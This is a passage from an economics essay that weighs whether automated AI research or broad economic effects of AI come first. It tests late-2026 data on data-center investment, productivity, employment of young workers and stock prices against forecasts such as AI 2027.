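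For the AI that chooses experiments, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied mostly on asking researchers. Six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for the leading companies, whose work needs more chips, and estimated 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth as many chips for each hour of their own work, so they progress at 30 times 22%, or about 7 times the normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland then raised the estimate to account for having 30 times as many researchers, each as good as the company's best, and lowered it somewhat for shared blind spots, which gave a multiplier of about 26. In a separate survey about a similar situation, five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave estimates from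 1.5x to 20x for AI progress as a whole.

The scenario accounts for the limit on computing power. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any person and thinks 50 times faster, but its algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of only 50. The dispute is about how tight the limit is, and there is little hard evidence. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since early 2025. But its supply of chips had also grown a lot, and it expected computing power to matter more as other obstacles were removed.

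If the skeptics are right about this, the economy becomes relevant again, because faster research would require many more chips, power stations and data centers, which take years to build and which investors have to pay for. During those years, customers would also have time to put existing AI models to work. The research-first view therefore depends on the software loop being fairly strong, though not on every figure in *Takeoff Forecast* being right.

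### How much of GDP is AI research?

Even a large speed-up at the AI companies would be hard to find in the national accounts, because the work is such a small part of the economy. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, makes it possible to estimate the effect. To a first approximation, the gain in the whole economy's productivity is the sum, over all activities, of each activity's share of output times its own productivity gain. If an industry with a 2% share becomes 10% more productive, the economy gains 0.2%. (Strictly, the weight for an industry is its sales divided by GDP, and the rule is exact only for small changes in an efficient economy. When the gain goes to one group of workers, the weight is what they cost.)

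Suppose the leading AI companies employ 5,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, for a total of $5 billion, or 0.016% of a $31 trillion economy. If AI doubled the researchers' output, the gain would be worth about 0.016% of GDP. The average revision to a quarter's growth rate is about half a percentage point, some thirty times larger.

The headcount and the pay are both rough estimates, but we can check them against a figure that is certainly too high. OpenAI's total costs in 2025, including computers and sales staff, were reportedly $34 billion, according to the newsletter series *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is 0.11% of GDP, and three companies of that size would make up a third of a percent. So even if the inputs were wrong by a factor of ten, doubling the researchers' output wouldn't be visible in GDP, though an error of a factor of a hundred would change that conclusion.

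National accountants also generally value a company's in-house research at what it cost. If the same people and chips produce twice as many discoveries, measured output hardly changes. It rises later, when other people use the resulting products.

But under Hulten's theorem, the effect on GDP is the sum of the gains from every activity, and people outside AI companies write code too. The United States has something like 1.7 million software developers. At $180,000 each in pay and benefits, they cost about $300 billion a year, or 1% of GDP. If coding agents doubled their output too, the gain would be about 1% of GDP, or sixty times the gain from the researchers. So even if AI companies could transform their own work without affecting GDP, the same tools could have a much larger effect once everyone else had them. The research-first view therefore has to assume a delay before that larger effect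 appears.

### Comparing the delays

In *AI 2027*, coding agents become useful around the end of 2025, and AI takes over coding at OpenBrain in March 2027. The gap is 12 to 18 months, depending on what counts as useful. In his 2020 essay, Kokotajlo suggested that new AI abilities might take several years to affect world GDP. If the delay is three years, the gains from the agents of early 2026 would show up in GDP in early 2029, more than a year after AI surpasses people at everything in the scenario.

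Even with a three-year delay, some gains come sooner because some firms adopt early. Suppose today's tools will eventually raise output by 5%, and adoption spreads evenly over ten years. After 18 months, output would be 0.75% higher, which adds half a percentage point a year to growth. Adoption usually starts more slowly than that, so the early gains would probably be smaller and hard to measure.

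The comparison also depends on AI research being automated as fast as it is in the scenario. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Those dates are about three years apart, which is long enough for the faster-adopting industries to show some gains before AI research is automated. If OpenAI misses its target by two or three years, a diffusion lag of several years will no longer be enough to explain why GDP hasn't moved.

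## Why might wide economic effects come first?

The research-first view requires AI to take over AI research before other employers get much out of it. Many people find that order implausible. Most technologies exist in weaker versions first, and people make money from those. If AI follows this pattern, then by the time it matches the best researchers, slightly weaker versions will already have changed a great many other jobs and moved GDP.

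### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, turned this expectation into a forecast about growth. He expected a "slow takeoff", where takeoff is the transition from weak AI to AI that transforms the world. He defined slow as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. To double in four years, output has to grow by 19% a year, nearly twice what China averaged during its long boom. This takeoff is therefore slow only compared with one in which growth goes from ordinary to explosive with little in between.

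Growth during the four years needn't be steady, which affects how much warning the test implies. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a short forum post, assumes that AI can fully substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. The table applies this model to a doubling in 2030, with human output held constant.

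| Year | AI output at year's end, relative to human output | Growth in total output that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 11% | 7% |
| 2028 | 33% | 20% |
| 2029 | 100% | 50% |
| 2030 | 300% | 100% |

Output falls just short of doubling over the four years to the end of 2029, and ordinary growth in what people produce would make up the difference. This scenario meets Christiano's test, yet AI adds only 2.4% to output in 2026. If the one-year doubling came in 2032 instead, AI would add about 0.3% in 2026, which would be very hard to detect in the GDP figures.

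If AI's output grew much faster than threefold a year, the world would fail the test. With fivefold growth, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced a third as much as people, so total output would have grown by only about a third in the previous four years.

Even the gentler path is hard to reconcile with a very short timeline, because it implies an extra 2.4% of world output in 2026, well above the small productivity effect that economists find. Christiano and Kokotajlo both saw this tension years ago, but Christiano mostly doubted the short timeline, while Kokotajlo mostly doubted the slow takeoff.

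### Why weaker AI should already make money

Christiano based his forecast on the premises that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact. So someone should build AI that makes the economy grow by 50% a year before anyone builds AI that makes it grow by 100%, and he expected the gap between the two to be years rather than months. He thought this argument had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

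The argument is about the whole economy because of how investors behave. If a company can build an AI that does most of the work of an accountant, paralegal or call center worker, it has a strong incentive to sell that AI right away rather than wait for one that does all of it.

Christiano thought the best objection was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are clever but have no real economy, while humans, their close relatives, built cities. Perhaps AI also has to cross some threshold before it is worth much. He answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being good at science or useful to anyone. AI developers are trying to make every model useful, so an AI at the chimpanzee's stage would be much more useful than a chimpanzee.

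Some people expect self-improving AI to cause a jump. Christiano similarly replied that slightly weaker AI would also improve itself, only more slowly. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker is harder to reconcile with this argument, since a business can hire it without reorganizing. But by Christiano's reasoning, an AI that isn't quite a drop-in worker should be only somewhat harder to install, and firms would put up with some trouble for the savings.

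Coding fits this account fairly well. Staff at Anthropic first copied short snippets from chatbots and later had agents that could write and edit whole files. People found each version useful before the next one existed. The change could still feel abrupt. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement from February 2026 that many of its researchers and engineers considered their jobs fundamentally different from what they had been two months earlier.

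The account fits less well outside coding. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, described AI as still "a rounding error in everyday life". Christiano's argument works best if AI that is a little worse than top researchers is also only a little worse than lawyers, nurses and managers at their own jobs. An AI that is excellent at code but mediocre at much else could earn a lot of money from an occupation that costs about 1% of GDP while adding little to the other 99%.

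### Does research need the same skills as other work?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave a different argument for the economy-first view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They think AI will raise growth mainly by doing ordinary work rather than research and development (R&D), and they begin with the small share of past growth that came from research.

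US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and TFP by 0.8%. BLS attributes 0.2 points of the TFP growth to R&D funded by private firms. Governments fund much less research, but its benefits seem to spread more widely, so Erdil and Barnett credit it with another 0.2 points. Together, private and public R&D account for half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of labor productivity growth. Around half of labor productivity growth came from giving workers more equipment.

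They estimate that a 1% increase in labor raises US output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more R&D. The US also spends about twenty times as much on all labor as on research labor. Even if research had caused all TFP growth, which they doubt, 1% more research would raise output by only about 0.3%. An AI that could do any job would therefore create most of its value outside research.

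This is a good argument about where most of the economic value is, but it doesn't show that wide economic effects will come before automated AI research. A company might automate AI research early even though that research is a tiny part of GDP.

Erdil and Barnett's argument about skills does bear on whether wide economic effects come first. They judged that pure reasoning, including writing and mathematics, was enough for six of the 14 tasks on a standard list for medical scientists, and for one of the five most important. Medical scientists also handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples and direct long studies. When Erdil and Barnett had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, much of the work again needed either physical presence or the ability to carry out complicated projects on a computer. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it will also be able to do a large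 share of more routine jobs. So they expect several disruptive waves of automation, visible to nearly everyone, before AI transforms science or growth.

Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers because AI researchers don't have to prepare tissue. But a weaker version of the argument still holds. AI researchers coordinate with colleagues and keep projects on track for months, as do people in marketing and finance, so an AI that could run a long research project alone could probably run a long marketing project too.

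Critics have replied that research tolerates more error than work such as bookkeeping, because one brilliant idea can make up for a hundred failed experiments. Advanced AI may also be expensive to run at first, in which case buyers would use it to replace the highest-paid workers, including AI researchers. Critics also reply that even if broad automation adds more to growth, faster research on AI, chips and weapons could do more to decide which countries hold power.

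In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett also argue that automated research would soon run short of chips. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.7. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output. If researchers and chips had equal weight and an elasticity of 0.7, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up research at most about fivefold. (With an elasticity of 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, there is no such limit.) Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and that it could be unusual enough to have an elasticity of 1 or higher.

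One part of their case has since weakened. In 2025 they pointed out that AI coding tools had given research only marginal gains, which was fair then, but coding agents have since come to write most of the code at AI companies. They also expected AI companies to profit more from ordinary office skills than from Nobel-level reasoning, but by late 2026 AI had proved famous theorems and most routine office jobs still existed.

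Erdil and Barnett's main prediction is still open, because AI has not fully taken over research either. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Anthropic considers it most likely that AI will keep speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of research. The article also reports that many observers see a large gap between coding on request and running a research program. If AI takes several years to close that gap, automation in other occupations has time to catch up with coding, much as Erdil and Barnett expect.

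### How much warning would the economy give?

If weaker AI does come first and makes money, it matters a great deal whether it arrives ten years or one year before full automation. Tom Davidson tried to estimate this gap in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

Davidson starts from AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized it. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and people earn about half of it, so AI at this level could add some $10 trillion a year. Davidson ends with AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks.

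The model measures the gap between these points in "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Halving the number of chips an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips available. Davidson's best guess was that the 100% AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the 20% AI, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

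How long it takes to cover this distance depends on who does the work:

- If AI contributed nothing, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, and a factor of 10,000 would take roughly eight years.
- AI that helps with research, and raises the output that pays for chips, cuts this to about five years on Davidson's best-guess inputs.
- Across 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, the median is about three years.

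The model also relates output to the share of tasks that AI automates. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can move to the other half and do twice as much of each, so output doubles. Output can rise further if AI does much more of its own half, until the tasks left to people limit it. If AI does a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³. The upper figure rests on Davidson's guess about how much the remaining tasks matter. The range is 1.25 to about 2 for 20% of tasks, and 4 to 64 for 75%.

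Davidson reports the median doubling time of world output at various points before full automation. The last column below shows the equivalent annual growth rates.

| Time before AI can do all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of world output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 years | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 years | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 year | 0.7 years | about 170% |

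Taken at face value, the table is evidence against short timelines. If AI were going to automate all cognitive work by 2031, the world economy should be growing about three times as fast as usual in 2026, but it isn't.

But the model assumes that firms use AI as soon as it can do a job, and Davidson says this makes the growth rates too high. He thinks the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year and AI that could overpower humanity may be many years shorter than the model implies, and "plausibly negative", meaning the economic effects could come last. He expects shorter delays in adopting AI within AI research and chip production.

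Davidson built one of the most detailed models of economic growth before full automation, but he thinks deployment delays could reverse the order, so that AI research is automated before wide economic effects appear. His model also shows that continuous progress does not guarantee much warning. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's review, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is still too steep to ski.

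In 2026, AI does a larger share of coding than of most other work, which further shortens the warning that wide economic effects would give. Davidson assumed that research on software and hardware would be somewhat easier to automate than other work, so that AI able to do 20% of tasks in the economy might already do 40% of research tasks. In the simulations where research is much easier to automate, AI has automated most of AI research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy. Those simulations look a lot like the view that AI research is automated first. An economy is somewhat closer to them if AI writes most of the code at AI companies but does little of the work elsewhere.

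### An economy that pays for its own automation

Davidson made what he called "hacky" assumptions about how investment would grow. Epoch AI's *GATE (2025)*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, makes investment a choice instead. It has three parts:

1. Spending on chips, chip factories, data centers and research adds to effective compute.
2. Effective compute, used for training AI and for running it, determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each.
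3. People, AI and capital together produce output. People consume some of it, and the rest goes into more AI and more of everything else.

Automating some tasks raises output, and the extra output pays for the computing power that automates the next ones. Because AI progress depends on this funding, it can't go far without economic growth, so GDP rises well before AI can do everything.

In the basic version of *GATE*, a planner who can see the future chooses how much to invest to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Such a planner would start building before the gains arrived, so investment should rise before productivity does. The data center boom fits that order, although real investors can't see the future and may be wrong. Epoch AI offers an optional version in which investors are unsure what more computing power will achieve, and expects this uncertainty to moderate investment.

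GATE can't easily represent AI's lead in coding because it models work as one simple, fixed set of tasks, without distinguishing routine from non-routine ones. If AI is far better at the work that improves algorithms than at everything else, an AI company may be able to make a lot of progress before automation elsewhere has funded any investment. Competition could widen the gap between AI research and other work, because a company might take computing power away from customers to beat a rival's research, while a planner who cares about consumption would have no reason to.

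### Slow diffusion, whatever AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect small economic effects in 2026, because under the theory of diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, AI takes decades to transform the economy. This reason doesn't depend on how far away powerful AI is.

Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* sets out the theory's four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and finally organizations, laws and habits change to suit them. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrated the stages with coding. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and the last stage would be software tailored to each person.

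The later stages also delay the earlier ones, because developers learn from how their systems perform in use. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, but Waymo's self-driving cars took two decades because the company had to show that each improvement worked on real roads.

Adoption figures can make diffusion look faster than it is. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but mostly for short periods, so it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it made people 25% more productive during those hours, labor productivity rose by between 0.125% and 0.875%. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

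They wrote in the guide that these delays would keep AI's impacts slow even if capabilities continued to advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the theory. They apply this to self-improving AI as well, because a better design wouldn't remove the many limits that lie outside the AI.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with the AI 2027 forecasters about the near term in their joint essay. On the research-first view, AI companies use the diffusion lag to build AI strong enough to get past the obstacles, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles would mostly remain. Small productivity effects in 2026 count more against a view that combines a short timeline with a model like Davidson's without the delays.

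Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open to one exception to their theory, recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan was telling a machine learning conference that people should take it seriously, and that the theory holds "unless and until" something like it causes a break, though he still maintained that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026). In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026) announced a research organization that will study the prospects of self-improvement, among other things, and repeated that human and organizational change sets the pace more than capability does.

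Coding is a hard test for this theory. Programmers need no license, they like new tools, and AI has become extremely good at what they do. Yet companies have kept most of them. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explain this by dividing knowledge work into deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it. AI reduces the work in the second stage, but they argue that better AI alone won't overcome what keeps people in the other two.

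The explanation is persuasive for most software companies, where writing the code was often not the slowest part. It is less persuasive for AI research, where the people who invent a new training method can use it in their next model with little extra work to deliver it. Newman, presenting the case of those who expect fast progress, also noted that AI can get better at coding in the lab, without the years of road testing that Waymo needed. The remaining constraints are deciding which experiments are worth running and having enough chips to run them. If AI learned to make those decisions well and there were enough chips, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about GDP for several more years and still be wrong about what was happening inside the AI companies.

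## What do the economic data show by late 2026?

By December 2026 we can check most of what *AI 2027* predicted about the economy for this year. But a prediction helps us choose between the research-first view and a long timeline only if the two lead us to expect different things. Companies might build data centers, graduates might struggle to find programming jobs and share prices might rise even if AI that can replace the best researchers is still decades away.

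### The investment boom

In *AI 2027*, yearly spending on data centers reaches $400 billion in 2025. Furman estimates that by late 2026 the US was spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centers and the equipment inside them. About $440 billion of that, or 1.3% of GDP, is above the 2015–2022 trend. The scenario's figure and Furman's cover different years and somewhat different equipment, but the boom is at least roughly as big as the scenario predicted.

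Furman estimated that the boom has raised GDP by 0.3%, or by 0.6% with the stock market boom, using the Federal Reserve's model, which has 284 equations covering households, firms, trade and financial markets. He entered the extra spending from mid-2024 onward and assumed that imports supply about 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction, or 75% overall. In the model, the Fed responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. The estimated unemployment rate is about 0.1 percentage points lower because of the boom, or 0.3 points lower with the stock market boom.

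Furman stresses that this is only one model. Trade data suggest that the import share is above 75%, which would make the effect smaller. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment boosted demand disproportionately in the first three quarters of 2025 but contributed less to GDP growth once imports were subtracted.

The boom is already a macroeconomic effect of AI, and it shows up in prices as well as GDP. Carollo and colleagues found that it has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that AI-related price increases, including some for software, have been large enough to raise headline inflation. So the claim that AI will have no effect on national statistics before it automates research is already false. The research-first view claims only that AI won't *noticeably* raise output first, and an increase of 0.6% over two years is hard to notice without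 a model.

The harder problem is to determine what the boom is evidence of. Carollo and colleagues attribute the spending to both current and expected demand for AI. A paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, discussed in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. That is a larger share of GDP than the United States spent on its railroad, highway or telecommunications booms. Customers' current use of AI would be difficult to cite as justification for that much spending, so expected demand must account for a large part of it.

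But investors could spend this much without expecting AI research to be automated. They might expect a technology on the scale of the internet, or they might be overestimating demand, as telecom investors did in the late 1990s. The boom fits both the research-first view and a long timeline. It also fits the economy-first view, since investment rises before productivity in Epoch AI's GATE model.

### Productivity

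US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), above the 2.8% forecasters had expected (24/7 Wall St., *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts*, 2026). One quarter's figure is very weak evidence that an AI boom has started, partly because these figures get revised. Newsroom America reported second-quarter growth of 1.4% in August, and by November the official figure was 2.1%.

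Productivity growth over a full year is a better guide. It was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is well above the 1.3% a year of 2013–2019, but slightly below the 2.4% that CSIS gives as the average since 2022. Productivity growth rose after the pandemic but did not rise further during the year in which coding agents took over most of the programming at AI companies.

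It is unclear how much of the improvement in productivity since 2022 is due to AI. CSIS's Philip Luck noted that through 2025, output grew about as fast as it had before the pandemic, while labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. AI could cause that, but so could firms that kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and then let staffing return to normal.

Luck compared industries to tell these explanations apart. If AI were responsible, the industries most exposed to it should have cut hours the most, or at least had the biggest acceleration in productivity. He tried six measures of exposure, one built from about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted either outcome. Keeping too many workers through 2021 did predict which industries later cut back, even in a regression that included the AI measures.

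This is good evidence that AI did not cause the initial pickup. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the industry productivity data end in 2024, before coding agents were widely used. Luck claims only to rule out effects big enough to change the productivity of whole industries by 2024.

Other attempts to isolate AI's contribution have given mixed results. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates it indirectly, because the national accounts have no line for AI. In the paper's baseline model, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs. Soto and colleagues grouped industries by exposure to AI and found faster productivity growth in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But the differences between the groups have been fairly steady over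 time, whereas a growing AI effect should widen them. We would expect mixed results like these if the effect were real but small.

Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), quotes Furman as saying that AI may have added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. Furman's estimate is an informed guess rather than the output of a model. If nearly all of the gain came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it is about 0.15 points a year, a fraction of the revision to a single quarter. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that he saw no AI miracle. By his calculation, TFP contributed nothing to labor productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and TFP growth turned negative in 2026.

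Furman also explained why large gains at some firms might not show up in the average. Perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and become much more productive. Most have not really adopted it. A third group has hired people to find out what AI can do, and for now those people add hours without adding output. A survey of US executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, is consistent with this account. The executives reported wide but shallow use of AI, and they perceived larger gains than could be measured.

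Slow growth in AI's effect on productivity is equally consistent with the research-first view and a long timeline. But it counts against Citrini Research's memo, in which output per hour is booming by late 2026.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The scenario's most specific prediction about jobs in 2026 is turmoil in the market for junior software engineers. The best-known evidence on this comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers each month.

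They scored each occupation by how far language models could take over its tasks, using ratings that GPT-4 had produced for an earlier study, and sorted the occupations into five groups. They then compared employment across groups for workers of the same age. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (89 instead of 110, with November 2022 as 100). In the data to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

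Workers over 30 show little or no such gap. Young workers lost ground because firms hired fewer of them, even though departures fell. The declines were largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and absent where they mostly use it as a collaborator.

Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by close to 20% from its peak in late 2022, according to *Pulling Up the Ladder* (2026), from the newsletter Building in Public, which drew on the 2025 version of the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study's results monthly, still showed large declines for this group in July 2026. Employment of developers over about 35 had grown. Customer service employment shows a similar pattern, and the overall result hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations. *AI 2027* correctly predicted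 that junior programmers would have a hard time, but not that young people in other office jobs exposed to AI would too.

### Is AI the cause?

Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) lists overhiring by technology firms, distortions from remote work, and interest rates, the explanation economists at Google preferred. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames a job market in which firms do little hiring or firing.

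The early timing supports the critics. The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and two papers cited in SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs* found that hiring in exposed occupations was already falling before that release. The AI of 2022 was also too weak to replace many people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of this. With their fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and other causes probably explain the earlier decline.

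Interest rates don't explain the later decline well. The occupations that suffer most from high rates, such as construction work, tend to have low exposure to AI. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and controlling for interest-rate sensitivity changes this to 17.8. The sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020, when rates mostly affected goods industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked.

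Overhiring is a stronger explanation. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, so some decline afterward was to be expected. According to the paper's figures, their relative position rose 13 points by mid-2020 and then fell 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The remaining 17 points need another explanation, and removing technology firms from the sample makes only a small difference.

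A generally weak market for new hires hurts young people more than older workers, who already have jobs, but it doesn't by itself explain why young people in AI-exposed occupations do worse than young people elsewhere. The same pattern appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later and need to be hired at that age.

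Two other weaknesses seem more serious to me than to the paper's critics in the press — they concern how big the effect is.

 

The first is education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 17.9-point decline shrinks to 9.1 points. Adding their controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The education control may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. The true effect could lie anywhere between the estimates with and without this control, or outside that range if something else about these occupations changed.

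The second is that the payroll sample may not represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew by 13.2 points among young workers in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, an increase within the margin of error. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The paper describes its results as correlations, not estimates of what AI caused.

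AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations since 2024, but nobody has established by how much. Even the full 19% would be consistent with a long timeline, because an AI can take over a junior employee's routine tasks while being far from able to run a research program. The effect on total employment is small because workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample when ChatGPT came out.

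### Evidence of no effect

The strongest study that finds no effect on jobs is by Anders Humlum and Emile Vestergaard, who linked data on which Danish workers had adopted AI to data on their employers. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed what people did at work and how they spent their time, but not whether they had a job, how many hours they worked or what they earned. Their evidence is more direct than the ADP study's in one respect, because it uses data on actual adoption instead of a score for what AI could do in an occupation.

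The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The decline in the ADP data comes from people firms never hired, and a study of workers who adopt AI could easily miss them. The Danish paper also dates from 2025, so it can't reflect the effects of 2026's agents.

US figures for the whole workforce also show little effect from AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. SIEPR also cites a July 2026 analysis in which job postings for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year. Those postings may be mostly for experienced developers, but their growth is evidence against turmoil across the whole profession.

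*AI 2027* predicted that AI would take some jobs and create others in 2026. This matches the even split among firms, but it would be true of almost any new technology. The scenario also predicted that people who can manage teams of AIs would be "making a killing". The ADP data show no sign of this in base pay, which has changed little with exposure to AI, but they exclude bonuses and shares, which would probably make up much of these people's earnings.

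### The stock market

The easiest prediction to check is that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026. The S&P 500 ended 2025 at about 6,845, and 24/7 Wall St. showed it at 7,694 in early November 2026, a rise of about 12%. Reaching 30% would have required another 16% gain in eight weeks.

*AI 2027* predicted more accurately which companies would lead. Furman calculates that seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about 40% of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about 50%.

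Like the data centers, these share prices depend on what people believe about future AI, and those beliefs can change quickly. Feng reported that the seven biggest technology companies lost about $800 billion in value on 23 July 2026, amid worries that AI spending was out of control. In Furman's model, if the data center boom ended and the AI gains in the stock market disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year. That could happen even if AI research were speeding up, and it would look like evidence against short timelines to anyone watching only GDP.

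The market's shortfall is stronger evidence against the forecasters' guess about investors than against their guess about AI. Investors who don't expect automated research won't pay more for stocks because of it, however close it is. A 30% rise wouldn't have shown that it was close either, since the market has risen that much in a year for other reasons.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened | Verdict | Research-first view or long timeline? |
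|---|---|---|---|
| Data center spending of $400 billion a year in 2025 | US spending about $440 billion a year above trend by late 2026 | Roughly right | Fits both |
| No figure for productivity in 2026 | Up 2.1% in the year to the third quarter; AI's part small | Nothing to check | Fits both |
| Some people automate routine parts of their jobs | Over 40% of US workers use AI at work | Right, but a safe prediction | Fits both |
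| Turmoil for junior programmers | Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 down about 20% from late 2022; cause disputed | Partly right | Fits both |
| AI takes some jobs and creates others | 5% of firms report any effect, evenly split | Right, but vague | Fits both |
| Stock market up 30% in 2026 | Up about 12% by early November | Almost certainly wrong | Hardly separates them |

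## How far should a small productivity effect shift the odds?

AI's small effect on US productivity so far fits both a long timeline and the research-first view. But other people who expect short timelines thought AI would be raising output by now, and they were wrong. The small effect should therefore lower the probability of a short timeline somewhat, by an amount that depends mainly on how much of that probability rested on the economy-first view.

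### A worked example

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 40% is the same as odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If small effects were half as probable under a short timeline as under a long one, seeing them would cut the odds of a short timeline from 2:3 (a 40% probability) to 1:3 (25%). If they were equally probable under both, seeing them wouldn't change the odds, however high that probability was.

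The numbers in the table below are illustrative rather than measured, and readers can substitute their own. "Small" means that AI adds less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a small effect by late 2026 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
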